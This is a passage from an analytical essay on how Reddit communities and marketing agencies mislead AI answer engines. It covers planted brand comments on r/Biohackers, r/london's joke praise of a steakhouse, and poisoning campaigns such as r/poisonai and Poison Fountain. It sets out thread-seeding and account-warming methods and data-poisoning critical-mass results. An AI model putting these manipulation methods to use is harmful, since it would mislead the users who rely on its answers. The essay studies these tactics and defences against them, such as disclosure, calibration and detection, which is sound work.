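Reddit can act on the comment itself. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit's systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that users' exposure to spam was 20 per cent lower than a year before. Software also screens accounts at sign-up, before they can post. Reddit also revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to a post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, covered in PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily* (2026). Revoking them matters because a planted comment with hundreds of votes looks more like a community's opinion.

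These numbers are large, but they include only what Reddit caught, and nobody outside the company can check how much it missed. A 20 per cent fall also leaves most of the earlier exposure. Exposure measures only what people see on Reddit, but an answer engine that retrieves a comment just once can pass it on to a user who never opens the site.

Speed matters as much as accuracy. Shanzila Ahmed's company, ReachLLM, places content on Reddit to get brands into AI answers. In the Bloomberg story that The Star carried, Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day, and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. Ahmed's answer is to keep posting, so that new content is always there to replace what Reddit removes. If the two rates are steady, the average number of planted posts online at any time is

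live posts = new posts per day × average days before removal

If an agency posts twice a day and Reddit removes each post after three days, about six posts are always online. Reddit can halve that number by removing posts twice as fast, but the agency can restore it by posting twice as often. The agency will stop only when posting costs more than a citation is worth, so detection works partly by raising the agency's costs.

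Reddit also depends on volunteer moderators, who made more than 52 per cent of removals in the second half of 2025. They often judge an account by reading its history, but PPC Land had earlier reported moderators' complaints that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide theirs. Some marketers have become moderators themselves, which makes them responsible for removing posts they planted. Ahmed said that creating and moderating new forums on narrow topics had helped some clients get cited.

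### The peptide posts on r/Biohackers

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some, such as insulin, are approved medicines, but members also discuss others that researchers have tested only in animals. The forum has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes a post in which the moderators explained that companies were using the forum for answer-engine optimisation.

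A moderator described the method in an interview that PPC Land relays. Someone posts a vague question that everyone has an opinion on, such as whether the hype about vitamin D is justified. Real members reply in large numbers, which makes the thread more likely to appear in AI answers. An agency then adds its client's brand at well-chosen places. The accounts have often been "warmed up" with posts about unrelated subjects so that they look like ordinary members. Most of the thread is therefore sincere, and the few planted comments benefit from the honest ones around them.

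The moderators said they had come to rely on pattern recognition to spot these campaigns, and they worried about punishing innocent members. They chose a rule that did not require them to decide who was lying. Members could no longer start separate threads on the two subjects but could still discuss them in weekly threads. This makes moderation easier, since there are a few long discussions to watch instead of hundreds of short ones, and it removes the popular question that the agencies relied on.

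Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer planted comments now reach AI answers. An engine can still retrieve a weekly thread, and older discussions remain online with whatever the companies added to them. Honest members also have more trouble finding a detailed account of side effects when it is on page four of a general thread. Still, the remedy seems proportionate, because the harm is much more serious than a badly chosen steakhouse. The moderators reported that teenagers were asking about compounds to make them taller, and that vendors were trying to sell to young people.

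### Deceit without a payer

Peptide companies have a product to sell and a budget to pay an agency, and they could be breaking the law, all of which can help investigators. A regulator can trace the payments, a platform can look for repeated mentions of the product, and both can raise the campaign's costs until it is unprofitable.

The members of r/london had no client and sold nothing. An investigator looking for who profited from the praise would have found Angus Steakhouse, which did get more diners but appears to have had no part in starting the joke. If Google or Tripadvisor punished whichever business the false praise favoured, they would punish the wrong party. A restaurant could also easily get a rival demoted by praising it in an obviously fake way.

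The review studies would not have pointed to r/london either. Luca and Zervas found fewer suspicious positive reviews for chains, and a chain that has been famous for decades faces little of the uncertainty that tempts a new restaurant to cheat. The Londoners acted because videos had drawn crowds of tourists to a different business. A platform could look for that kind of pressure, but would not find it in ownership records or star ratings.

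Deterrence works differently too. The Londoners gained a shorter queue or a laugh, and they faced no legal penalty. The most Reddit could do was close their accounts. This might deter a regular more than a spammer, because a spammer can buy another account the next day, while a regular would lose years of history and acquaintances. But Reddit would need a rule against insincere restaurant recommendations, and someone would have to decide which ones broke it. That job would probably fall to the moderators, and r/london's moderators had joined in the joke when readers reported a thread as spam.

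r/poisonai should be an easier case, because its members invent facts about real people and the forum is well known for it. Reddit nevertheless appears to have left it open. In August 2026, two months after the false reports of the president's death, Gray put its following at 46,000. Reddit's statement to Gray described its work against spam and cited a policy on AI-generated content that "deliberately misleads people about real-life events", but announced no action against the forum. That part of the policy would not apply to stories that members wrote themselves. A report that the vice president died at 205 is also easy to defend as satire, and a platform that removed every false statement of that kind would have to remove a great deal of comedy.

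An answer engine's operators can stop retrieving r/poisonai without waiting for Reddit to act, but if they stop retrieving r/london, they also lose its members' advice on night buses.

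## The case that communities may mislead outsiders

The remedies so far screen out, discount or punish r/london's false praise of Angus Steakhouse. The members could argue that they owe an answer engine nothing. They wrote for other Londoners, who got the joke, and no company asked their permission before using their posts. A company that presents a local joke as advice is responsible for that mistake.

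This complaint has some force. Google pays Reddit for access to posts that Reddit's users wrote for free. Triedman, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the moderation on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, so that answers increasingly rely on the judgement of moderators and editors. Most of these people are volunteers who joined to look after a community, not to check facts for a search company. But anyone who posts on an open forum knows that strangers can read the post. Even if members owe nothing to the company that runs an answer engine, that doesn't entitle them to lie to the people who use it.

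A better argument starts from the damage that publicity can do. A quiet swimming spot stops being quiet once an engine recommends it to everyone who asks. Silence seems the obvious protection, but it works only if everybody keeps it. Suppose 1,000 people know the spot, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming it online in a given year. The chance that nobody does is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so the secret will probably be out within a year, and an engine may need only one post to find it. A decoy needs just a few people to take part. It also hides the fact that there is a secret, whereas a refusal to answer confirms that there is something worth looking for. Locals who cannot close a beach or charge for entry may feel that a false trail is the only defence they have.

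### Who hears the truth in a fishing harbour

In *When to Bear False Witness*, Palmer (1993) compared radio conversations among lobster fishers in two Maine harbours during the summer of 1989. Lobsters gather in a few areas and move little, so knowing where a rival is catching them is valuable. Everyone nearby can listen to the radio, so a fisher who reports a good catch tells both friends and competitors, much as a forum member does.

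Southern Harbor had 28 fishers, nearly all from families that had lived there since the 1870s. Middle Harbor had more than 75 in summer, including many recent arrivals, and boats from neighbouring harbours fished much of the same water. Palmer noted whether each conversation included a report of a catch, which gave listeners some idea of where the lobsters were.

| | Southern Harbor | Middle Harbor |
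|---|---|---|
| Conversations recorded | 503 | 565 |
| Share with any catch report | 45% | 11% |
| Share reporting a better catch than usual | 10% | 2% |

In only one Middle Harbor conversation did anyone give the exact location of a good catch. The two speakers were fairly new fishers, and they did not finish the conversation after an established fisher broke in to object that "no one would say anything if they were catching lobsters like that". In Southern Harbor, good reports often included the precise place, and the fisher who employed Palmer as a deckhand moved traps because of them.

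Most fishers in both harbours had grown up with the same religious teaching against lying, so Palmer attributed the difference to their relationships. In Southern Harbor, a fisher's rivals were also neighbours who would remember a favour. The comparison cannot prove this explanation, because the harbours differed in several ways and Palmer could seldom check whether a report was true. Still, people probably consider who is listening when they decide how candid to be. Answer engines give a forum that used to be like Southern Harbor an audience of strangers who will never return a favour. If Palmer's explanation is right, people there will be less candid.

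Fishers also have more specific customs about whom they tell the truth. Palmer cites the anthropologist James Acheson, who found that Maine lobster fishers are honest with close relatives and with equally skilled fishers who can offer something as useful in return, and that would-be leaders are honest with young fishers whose loyalty they want. Palmer also cites Raoul Andersen's study of crews on Newfoundland's deep-sea trawlers, among others, for the expectation that fishers speak more honestly when rivals can check what they say. In Alaska, commercial crews form radio groups and scramble their signals so that members can share where the fish are without telling the rest of the fleet, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2017). A group may be two lifelong friends or as many as nine boats.

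A community may also judge its members by a different standard from the one outsiders apply. *Do Norms Count* (Gezelius, 2002) describes a Norwegian fishing community whose moral norms determined which breaches of fishing law its members would punish informally and which they would let pass. The study supports the general point, though it concerns compliance with the law rather than lies to rivals.

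Olsen and Thuen's *Secret Places* (2013) describes how hunters and fishers in northern Norway use both secrecy and deception to guard places, often because they want to avoid competitors. *Fishing for fairness*, in King's Review, argues that Maine fishermen help conserve the stock when they limit what their peers know, whether or not they mean to. That is plausible, although the same secrecy also protects whoever got there first.

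These customs justify less deception than they might seem to. Palmer recorded mostly silence in Middle Harbor, with only "several obvious lies". A Maine angling column in the Sun Journal (2012) advises anglers to refuse to reveal a favourite fishing hole, joking that they would have to kill anyone they told, rather than lie about it. When the columnist asked a caller to a radio programme how to tell that a fisherman was lying, the caller replied, "When you see his lips move." Fishers who deceive one another know that everybody does it, so they listen with suspicion, and they can mislead their rivals in return. Someone who asks an answer engine about lunch has not joined in any such mutual deception and doesn't know that it is going on.

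### Bargaining with data

Some people who defend false posts have no secret place to protect but object to the companies themselves. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that technology companies depend on data the public produces, which gives the public power over them. People can use that power by withholding or deleting their data (a data strike), deliberately supplying harmful data (data poisoning), or giving their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer (conscious data contribution). Posting a decoy on a forum resembles data poisoning, while staying silent is closer to a data strike.

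Poisoning is appealing as a bargaining tool because a group could demand a change of policy in exchange for the "antidote". But Vincent and colleagues call it "inherently deceptive", warn that it may be illegal, and expect a constant arms race with the company. Helping a competitor involves no deceit and may need relatively few people. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of a system's users could bring a rival to around 80 per cent of its best possible performance.

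Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group must be to influence software that learns from its data. Their model covers classifiers, which sort things into categories. Members of the group make an agreed change to their own data so that the software will associate a certain pattern with the category they want. The critical mass is the smallest share of the population that can achieve a chosen success rate. If members control both their data and its category label, and the software learns as well as possible, then

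critical mass ≤ Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ)

Here S is the success rate the group wants, and ξ is an upper limit on how much of the ordinary data already contains the pattern. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly that data favours some other category.

Suppose the group wants to succeed 90 per cent of the time and Δ has its least favourable value, 1. If one in a thousand ordinary records contains the pattern, a group making up about 1 per cent of the population is enough. If one in twenty does, the formula guarantees success only if the group makes up at least 33 per cent. Small groups therefore have the most influence over patterns that are rare in everyone else's data.

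The team tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using software that tagged each CV with skills. Fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough for nearly perfect success. When members could change the CV but not its label, they needed a few hundred.

Campaigns can interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that groups that succeeded almost every time on their own could have their success rate fall to nearly 25 per cent when others acted at the same time. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) found that a group's absolute size matters as well as its share of users, because a larger group can work out more accurately how to influence the software. This may make big platforms more vulnerable than small ones.

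These results all concern software that learns from data, so they do not show how many people it takes to mislead an engine that retrieves pages. One person can be enough, as the reporter with the hot-dog ranking showed.

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They think a company and its users simply want different things, and that users may legitimately coordinate to get what they want. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions efforts to win more exposure for under-represented musicians and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. It is easy to sympathise with a driver who wants better pay from an app that sets the terms of work. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such coordination as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design decisions.

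The groups that now feed false text to AI systems have different aims. The people behind Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, say they agree with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence is "a threat to the human species". Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) quotes them as wanting to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" in response. Futurism reports that, according to a source who spoke to The Register, members work for major American AI companies. Tom's Guide says r/poisonai aims to show how readily AI systems present falsehoods as fact. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports a wider aim of making future models less useful, and warns of collateral damage.

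A group that wants to expose unreliable AI succeeds when somebody notices a false answer, but one that wants to damage AI has no reason to care whether readers notice. If damage is the only aim, the argument from bargaining power does not apply either, because no concession from a company would end the campaign. The only remaining argument is that AI is dangerous enough to justify misleading its users. Someone who accepts Hinton's warning could still doubt that wrong answers to ordinary questions would make anybody safer.

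### The people who receive the answer

The user eats the steak, not the company that copied the posts. That user never chose r/london as a source and may not know the answer came from there. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that lying on a dating site may protect a person's privacy but makes the site worse for everyone else. They also warn of harm to systems that support medical decisions or help people with disabilities.

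Their doubts are greatest about shared resources. They think poisoning Wikipedia would very likely do "substantially more harm than good", since it would hurt readers worldwide and companies nobody meant to target. They describe Reddit's data as a kind of commons too. So the best-known academic case for data leverage gives little support to filling a public forum with false recommendations.

Newcomers to a forum are especially vulnerable. Somebody who moved to London last week may read r/london to stop being an outsider, but does not yet know the joke about Angus Steakhouse. Regulars can explain it, but only to newcomers who ask. On a health forum such as r/Biohackers, a misunderstanding could do much more harm. The people who planted false posts there worked for companies and had no community to protect, but false praise of a drug is just as dangerous to a newcomer who believes it, whoever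 wrote it.

Scale also matters. Suppose a decoy costs each person who follows it £10. A local who misleads one stranger in a pub causes a £10 loss, but if an answer engine repeats the same lie to 10,000 visitors who act on it, they lose £100,000 between them. Defenders can say that the company running the engine multiplied the harm, and it deserves much of the blame. But a community member who writes a decoy hoping that AI will repeat it, as at least one Londoner did, shares the responsibility.

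The case for secrecy also depends on whose place it is. The Londoners who complained about the queue at the Black Pig did not own the stall, and its owners may well have been delighted with it. Tourists have as much right to buy a sandwich there as anybody else. The case is much stronger when more visitors would destroy the place, such as the nesting site of a rare bird.

### Silence, decoys and dangerous falsehoods

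Suppose locals want to protect a small cove. They could say nothing about it, praise a dull beach two miles away, or tell visitors that a beach with dangerous currents is safe. All three might keep the cove quiet, but they do not deserve the same judgement.

Silence leaves visitors no worse off than if the forum did not exist. People have no general duty to tell strangers about every pleasant place they know, and an outsider can still find the cove with a map. Silence becomes wrong when the locals know of a danger that visitors do not, for instance when people have started going to the cove without knowing that the tide cuts it off.

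A decoy uses visitors' trust to send them somewhere worse. The loss may be small, and protecting a fragile place may justify it, but the locals are imposing it on someone else. They should at least have tried an honest refusal first. By that standard, r/london's decoy was funny but hard to defend as necessary, since it could only save time in a queue.

Keeping a place secret never justifies calling a dangerous beach safe. A visitor could drown, and the writer cannot know who will read the post or whether they can swim. A false warning that a cove is full of sewage can also do harm, even if it is meant only to keep people away, because readers who discover the lie have less reason to believe the next warning, which may be true.

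Public attitudes seem to fit these distinctions fairly well. According to *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023), most people accept some lies that help others, but think the moral damage done by harmful lies outweighs the benefits of helpful ones. They therefore see a person who is always honest as more moral than one who first finds out how honesty would affect others. A fisher who misleads a rival at the dock at least knows the rival, but someone who posts a decoy on a public forum doesn't know who will read it, and so can't find out how honesty would affect them.

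### Keeping a secret without repeating a lie

An answer engine could leave the cove out and recommend a lifeguarded beach that the council already advertises, which would avoid both exposing the cove and sending people to the wrong beach. The locals' wish for privacy is a reason not to publish their secret, but it does not justify deceiving the user.

iNaturalist, a website where the public records wildlife, offers a precedent from conservation. It shows only approximate locations for many threatened species and marks them as obscured, so readers know that the exact locations are withheld. An engine could likewise tell users that it does not give exact locations for sensitive sites. Even that notice might attract attention to a swimming spot, so in that case the engine could just avoid claiming that its list is complete.

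Somebody would have to decide which secrets to withhold, and a rule that withheld many would favour people who already have local friends. It seems reasonable to withhold a place when extra visitors would damage it and its location is known only from a few community posts. A restaurant that advertises for customers would not qualify, even if its regulars want to keep it to themselves. Nor would a place where visitors need the information to stay safe.

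A community could accept this arrangement more easily than it might expect. Vincent and colleagues note that when a company detects poisoned data and deletes it, the poisoning has the same effect as a data strike. Likewise, if an engine recognises a decoy and drops it, the effect is the same as if the community had said nothing. The locals' cove stays off the engine's list, even though the engine no longer sends tourists to the wrong beach.

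## The case for showing readers the source and the doubt

An answer engine often cannot detect whether a forum is sincere, so it cannot filter out every decoy. Supporters of disclosure think that in these cases it should show users who makes the claim, what they might gain from it, whether independent sources agree, and the engine's confidence in it. Users can then decide how much to trust, for example, a stranger's recommendation of a steakhouse.

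Disclosure is easier for an engine than most other remedies. To discount r/london's praise by the right amount, an engine must estimate how likely the forum is to be honest about restaurants. To report that the praise comes from one Reddit forum and that no critic in the search results repeats it, the engine only has to keep track of where its passages came from. It can report this truthfully whether or not the Londoners were joking, and without accusing anyone. Users may also recognize a joke the engine missed. Someone who once lived in London, for example, might get it as soon as they see where the praise came from.

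### Four kinds of signal

An engine can signal doubt in several ways, which require different information.

| Signal | Example | What the engine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "Users of one London forum say it serves the best steak." | A record of where the claim came from |
| Warning about motive | "Some of them wanted to keep tourists away from other places." | Evidence of what the speakers gain, and of whether they acted on it |
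| Stated confidence | "It is probably open on Sundays." | A good estimate of how often such answers are right |
| Declining to answer | "I can't find a reliable source on this." | A judgement that the evidence is too poor to pass on |

An answer engine may have conclusive evidence that a source said something but no reliable evidence that it is true. For example, if a forum praises a restaurant and the engine writes "Londoners definitely recommend this place", the word "definitely" is justified only for the fact that people praised it, but a visitor will take it to mean that the restaurant is good.

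Attribution is the easiest signal to provide, but it can backfire. "Users of one London forum" sounds like people who know the city, and many readers seek out community advice for that local knowledge. A decoy recommendation relies on readers' trust in that knowledge. Attribution is more useful when the engine adds that it found nobody outside the forum who agrees.

### A weak answer and a better one

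Suppose someone asks "Where should a visitor eat steak in London?" and the search returns newspaper reviews of two restaurants, the r/london threads, and a press report about the joke. A weak answer might read:

> Locals widely consider Angus Steakhouse the best place for steak in London, and its steak sandwich is a particular favourite. Opinions may vary, and AI answers can contain mistakes.

A better one, with A and B standing for the restaurants in the reviews, might read:

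> I suggest A or B. Newspaper critics ate at both and praised the steak, though the choice between them is a matter of taste. You may also see Angus Steakhouse recommended on Reddit's London forum. Press reports from 2024 describe that praise as a joke, partly meant to keep tourists away from places Londoners like. The critic Jay Rayner called the chain "not awful" but said better places charge the same.

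The weak answer presents a few threads as the opinion of a whole city. The better answer names the forum and begins with people who ate the food and had no part in the joke. It mentions a motive because journalists reported one, so the engine isn't guessing about anyone's character. Rayner's remark keeps the reader from concluding that insincere praise means the steak is terrible.

Both answers express doubt, but the weak one does so in a generic closing sentence, which gives the visitor no reason to doubt the steakhouse more than anything else in the answer. The better answer puts the doubt next to the claim it concerns.

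A visitor in a hurry might prefer only the first two sentences of the better answer. The rest is worth including if the user asks about Angus Steakhouse or is likely to see the praise elsewhere.

Newspapers never cover most decoys, so the engine usually can't cite a report of the joke. It could still write, "Members of one Reddit forum praise Angus Steakhouse, but I found no critic who recommends it." This is less helpful than the full answer, but it is honest and doesn't require the engine to detect the deception.

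### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies' published rules for their models support much of this. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to mention doubt when it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", especially when the model is less sure or a mistake would do more harm. OpenAI wants its models to use ordinary phrases such as "If my sources are correct", and to give percentages only when someone asks for them. It also wants them to present opinions as subjective rather than as uncertain facts, which suits a question about the best steak.

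One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the steakhouse problem. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has explained. A good answer attributes the possible reasons to reports and adds that there is no official confirmation. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states a reason as fact and one that merely calls everything speculation.

Anthropic has similar rules for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites" and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people.

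Anthropic's rule against deception applies to attribution too, because it covers false impressions that a model creates through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". "Londoners on Reddit recommend Angus Steakhouse" is technically true, but even with a correct link beside it, the sentence would mislead the user if the engine had retrieved the report about the joke and left it out.

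r/london is harder to treat with scepticism than an unreliable website, because most of its advice is sound. Anthropic says it might give Claude more specific guidance on how to weigh search results, among other subjects, and it may not publish all such guidance.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules. It lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among several behaviours that often need their own training techniques.

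### Calibration

An engine is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct.

Suppose an engine gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80 per cent. It gives another 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 16 right, which is 40 per cent. The gaps are 10 and 20 points. Researchers often average such gaps, weighted by the number of answers, to get the expected calibration error:

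0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points

A low calibration error shows only that an engine's confidence is right on average. If an engine relies on a forum for 1,000 answers, states 90 per cent confidence in each, and gets 900 right, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But suppose the forum's members had a reason to mislead outsiders on 50 of those questions, and the engine got only 10 of them right. Its success rate was 20 per cent on the questions where users needed a warning, but the overall figure hides this because the engine got 890 of the other 950 right, or about 94 per cent.

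With a good estimate of its chance of being right, an engine can work out when to hedge. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The company gives no numbers, but suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −4 and −15 points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are

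- plain answer: 10p − 15(1 − p)
- hedged answer: 8p − 4(1 − p)
- no answer: 0

The engine scores best by answering plainly when p is above about 85 per cent, hedging when it is between 33 and 85, and declining when it is below 33. If the question concerns a drug, and a wrong answer loses 80 points when hedged and 300 when plain, the engine should decline below 91 per cent, hedge between 91 and 99, and answer plainly above 99. An engine that is 70 per cent sure should therefore give a hedged answer about a steakhouse and no answer about a dose.

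### How readers respond to links and doubts

Disclosure helps only if readers use the information. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how people respond to disclosure in an experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. One group saw plain AI answers, and another saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. The other four groups each saw the AI answers with one addition: links to sources, coloured highlighting to show doubt, the percentage of users who had supposedly found them helpful, or an explanation beforehand of how AI search works. Everyone rated each answer on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral averaged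 the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7, with bias counting against an answer.

| Version | Change in trust from the plain AI answer | Change in time spent on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +5.9 seconds |
| Highlighted doubt | −0.16 | −5.1 seconds |
| Other users' ratings | +0.02 | −1.7 seconds |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | −1.3 seconds |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | −2.5 seconds |

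The effects of other users' ratings and of the explanation were too small to distinguish from chance.

Links raised trust whether or not they were valid. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral prepared versions in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted these versions almost as much as the ones with valid links. Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed a bad link even in the first answer they saw, where they spent the most time. This is strong evidence for the objection that citations can lead readers to trust answers more than they should.

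Green highlighting marked statements that Google had supposedly confirmed elsewhere, and orange marked those where it had found different content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the figures imply that the version with both colours hardly changed trust, although Li and Aral describe both versions as reducing it.

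Lower trust is not necessarily bad, because the researchers highlighted claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online. But they measured trust in the whole answer, so the results don't show whether people doubted the right sentences. More worrying, people who saw the highlighting spent less time on the answers, when a warning ought to make them look more closely. This is possibly because the researchers had removed all the links from the highlighted answers, which left nothing to check. No group saw links and doubts together, so the experiment did not test the full disclosure that supporters want.

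All these effects are also small for a seven-point scale. People may treat restaurant tips differently from claims about gun control, and Li and Aral caution that results may vary for more mundane searches.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports another large experiment, which also recorded how people checked answers. It compared doubt shown for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations an answer describes, and for the answer as a whole. Showing doubt for tokens made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. Some people may therefore treat a display of doubt as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

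How an answer engine words its doubt also matters. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes controlled studies that found expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they support the answer only weakly. Explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions. Designs that force people to think for themselves may reduce overreliance, but they require effort that someone choosing where to eat lunch may not want to make.

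### Citations that don't support the answer

Misplaced trust in links matters more because the links don't always support the text. Li and Aral found problems in two of the nine answers they collected from Google in January 2024. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation. The vaccine answer recommended a booster for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range. Nine answers are too few to estimate an error rate, and Google has changed its system since then, but earlier audits that Li and Aral cite also found that AI search often gets its sources wrong. One of the two citations in DuckDuckGo's answer about the president's rabies also failed to support the text.

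A company can reduce such errors by having software compare each sentence with the page it cites. But that would not catch a decoy. Posters on r/london did write that Angus Steakhouse serves the best steak sandwich, so an answer that repeats the claim would match its source even though the posters didn't mean it.

A reader who followed the link would be less likely to be fooled. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* advises users to review cited sources because the original sites may contain important context that Claude left out. On r/london, that context includes the clues that gave the joke away. The advice is good, but it relies on readers to check the sources, and Li and Aral's participants did not seem to notice even a broken link.

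### Training a model to say it does not know

Training often rewards a model for guessing, so teaching it to decline to answer takes deliberate work. Shin, Cha and colleagues (*ERA*, 2026) trained two small open models, one Llama and one Qwen, to recognise when neither their memory nor the retrieved passages contained an answer.

The team first asked a model each training question several times without any retrieved passages. If it was right often enough, they counted the answer as something it knew. GPT-4o then judged whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. If the model knew the answer or the passages contained it, training rewarded the correct answer and discouraged "I don't know". Otherwise, training rewarded "I don't know" and discouraged everything else, including the correct answer, since it could only have been a lucky guess.

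The method also separates weak evidence from conflicting evidence. A single score of 50 per cent could mean that the model has no information, or that it has good evidence on both sides. ERA has the model assign evidence to four possibilities: that the answer is in its memory, in the passages, in both or in neither. If E is the total evidence, the share of belief that remains uncommitted is

u = 4 / (4 + E)

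The uncertainty, u, is 1 when there is no evidence, 0.4 when the amount of evidence, E, is 6, and 0.1 when E is 36. The software makes one such estimate from the question alone and another with the passages included, then calculates how strongly the two conflict. Training gives extra weight to examples where the conflict is strong and the estimate that includes the passages has little uncertainty.

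Shin and colleagues compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that also trains models to abstain. They used three sets of factual questions and passages from Wikipedia.

| Measure | Llama, earlier method | Llama, ERA | Qwen, earlier method | Qwen, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 49% | 54% | 44% | 62% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 60% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
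| Refusals that were justified | 48% | 51% | 57% | 72% |

ERA improved the overall balance for both models, but neither reliably refused the right questions. About half of the Llama model's refusals were unnecessary, and the Qwen model still tried to answer 59 per cent of the questions it should have declined. In another test on news events, some with altered articles, ERA did much better than the earlier method, which had refused too often.

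Forum deception would be a harder test for ERA, because its training needs a correct answer to each question and there is none for the best steak in London. The method also tends to favour strong retrieved evidence when it conflicts with the model's memory. This is usually sensible, because a model's memory goes out of date. News of a president's real death would contradict what the model had learned in training, but so did r/poisonai's false story about President Trump. A model that had learned that Angus Steakhouse is a tourist trap might likewise favour five retrieved threads praising it.

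### Rare and specific warnings

If every answer ends with a warning that AI makes mistakes, people will probably stop reading the warning. Li and Aral's explanation of AI search offers some indirect evidence for this. It described the technology's weaknesses as well as its strengths and had no average effect on trust. OpenAI has a related concern that models asking permission for every trivial action could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

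Constant hedging would also make an engine useless for choosing between restaurants. If every forum recommendation came with the warning "locals may be misleading you", visitors couldn't tell which ones to doubt, and they would trust honest forums less along with dishonest ones.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that an engine should warn only when it has a specific reason, and should state that reason. How well this works depends heavily on how often the engine wrongly flags honest answers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 forum-based answers repeat a deception. If the engine warns about all 10,000, only 1 per cent of its warnings are right. If it spots signs of a motive to deceive in 60 of the deceptive answers and wrongly sees them in 2 per cent of the honest ones, it issues 258 warnings, and 23 per cent are right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of the honest answers, it would issue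 about 80 warnings, and readers would have good reason to take them seriously because three-quarters would be right.

Because the engine warns rarely, 40 deceptive answers in this example carry no warning, and readers may take that as approval. The engine can reduce this risk by naming the forum in every answer that depends on one and saying when it found no independent support. This takes only a few words and doesn't accuse anyone. On subjects such as unapproved drugs, where a missed deception could injure someone, the engine should accept more false alarms or decline to answer.

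People might not act on such warnings. A search company could test this by showing some users a specific doubt with a link to the evidence, and recording whether they open the link or choose a different restaurant. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run this kind of experiment on real searches, and that they are unlikely to publish the results.

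## Can a deceptive consensus be told from an honest one?

If an answer engine could reliably recognise a deceptive consensus, it could drop the threads that praise Angus Steakhouse and keep r/london's advice on night buses. Weighting sources, discounting motives and policing platforms all require some ability to detect deception. An engine has no grounds to give a forum's restaurant advice less weight unless it suspects the forum of misleading people about restaurants, and Reddit won't remove a decoy it mistakes for sincere praise. Exclusion and the simplest form of disclosure work without detection, so the case for them gets stronger the less reliable detection is.

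Agreement alone does not prove deception, since fifty Londoners may praise a restaurant simply because it is good. A detector needs some other difference between sincere and insincere praise. Researchers have mostly looked for one in the wording of posts and the behaviour of the accounts that publish them.

### Wording

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) used 400 fake hotel reviews, each written by a different online worker for a dollar. The workers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, favourable review that appeared to come from a guest. The team mixed these with 400 genuine-looking five-star Tripadvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels.

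Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62, 57 and 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were mostly too trusting, and one called fewer than 12 per cent of the reviews deceptive. A classifier trained on single words, pairs of words and psychological categories of words was right 89.8 per cent of the time on hotels it had not seen in training. Genuine reviews tended to contain concrete words such as "floor", "bathroom" and "small", while fake ones used "husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "Chicago" more often.

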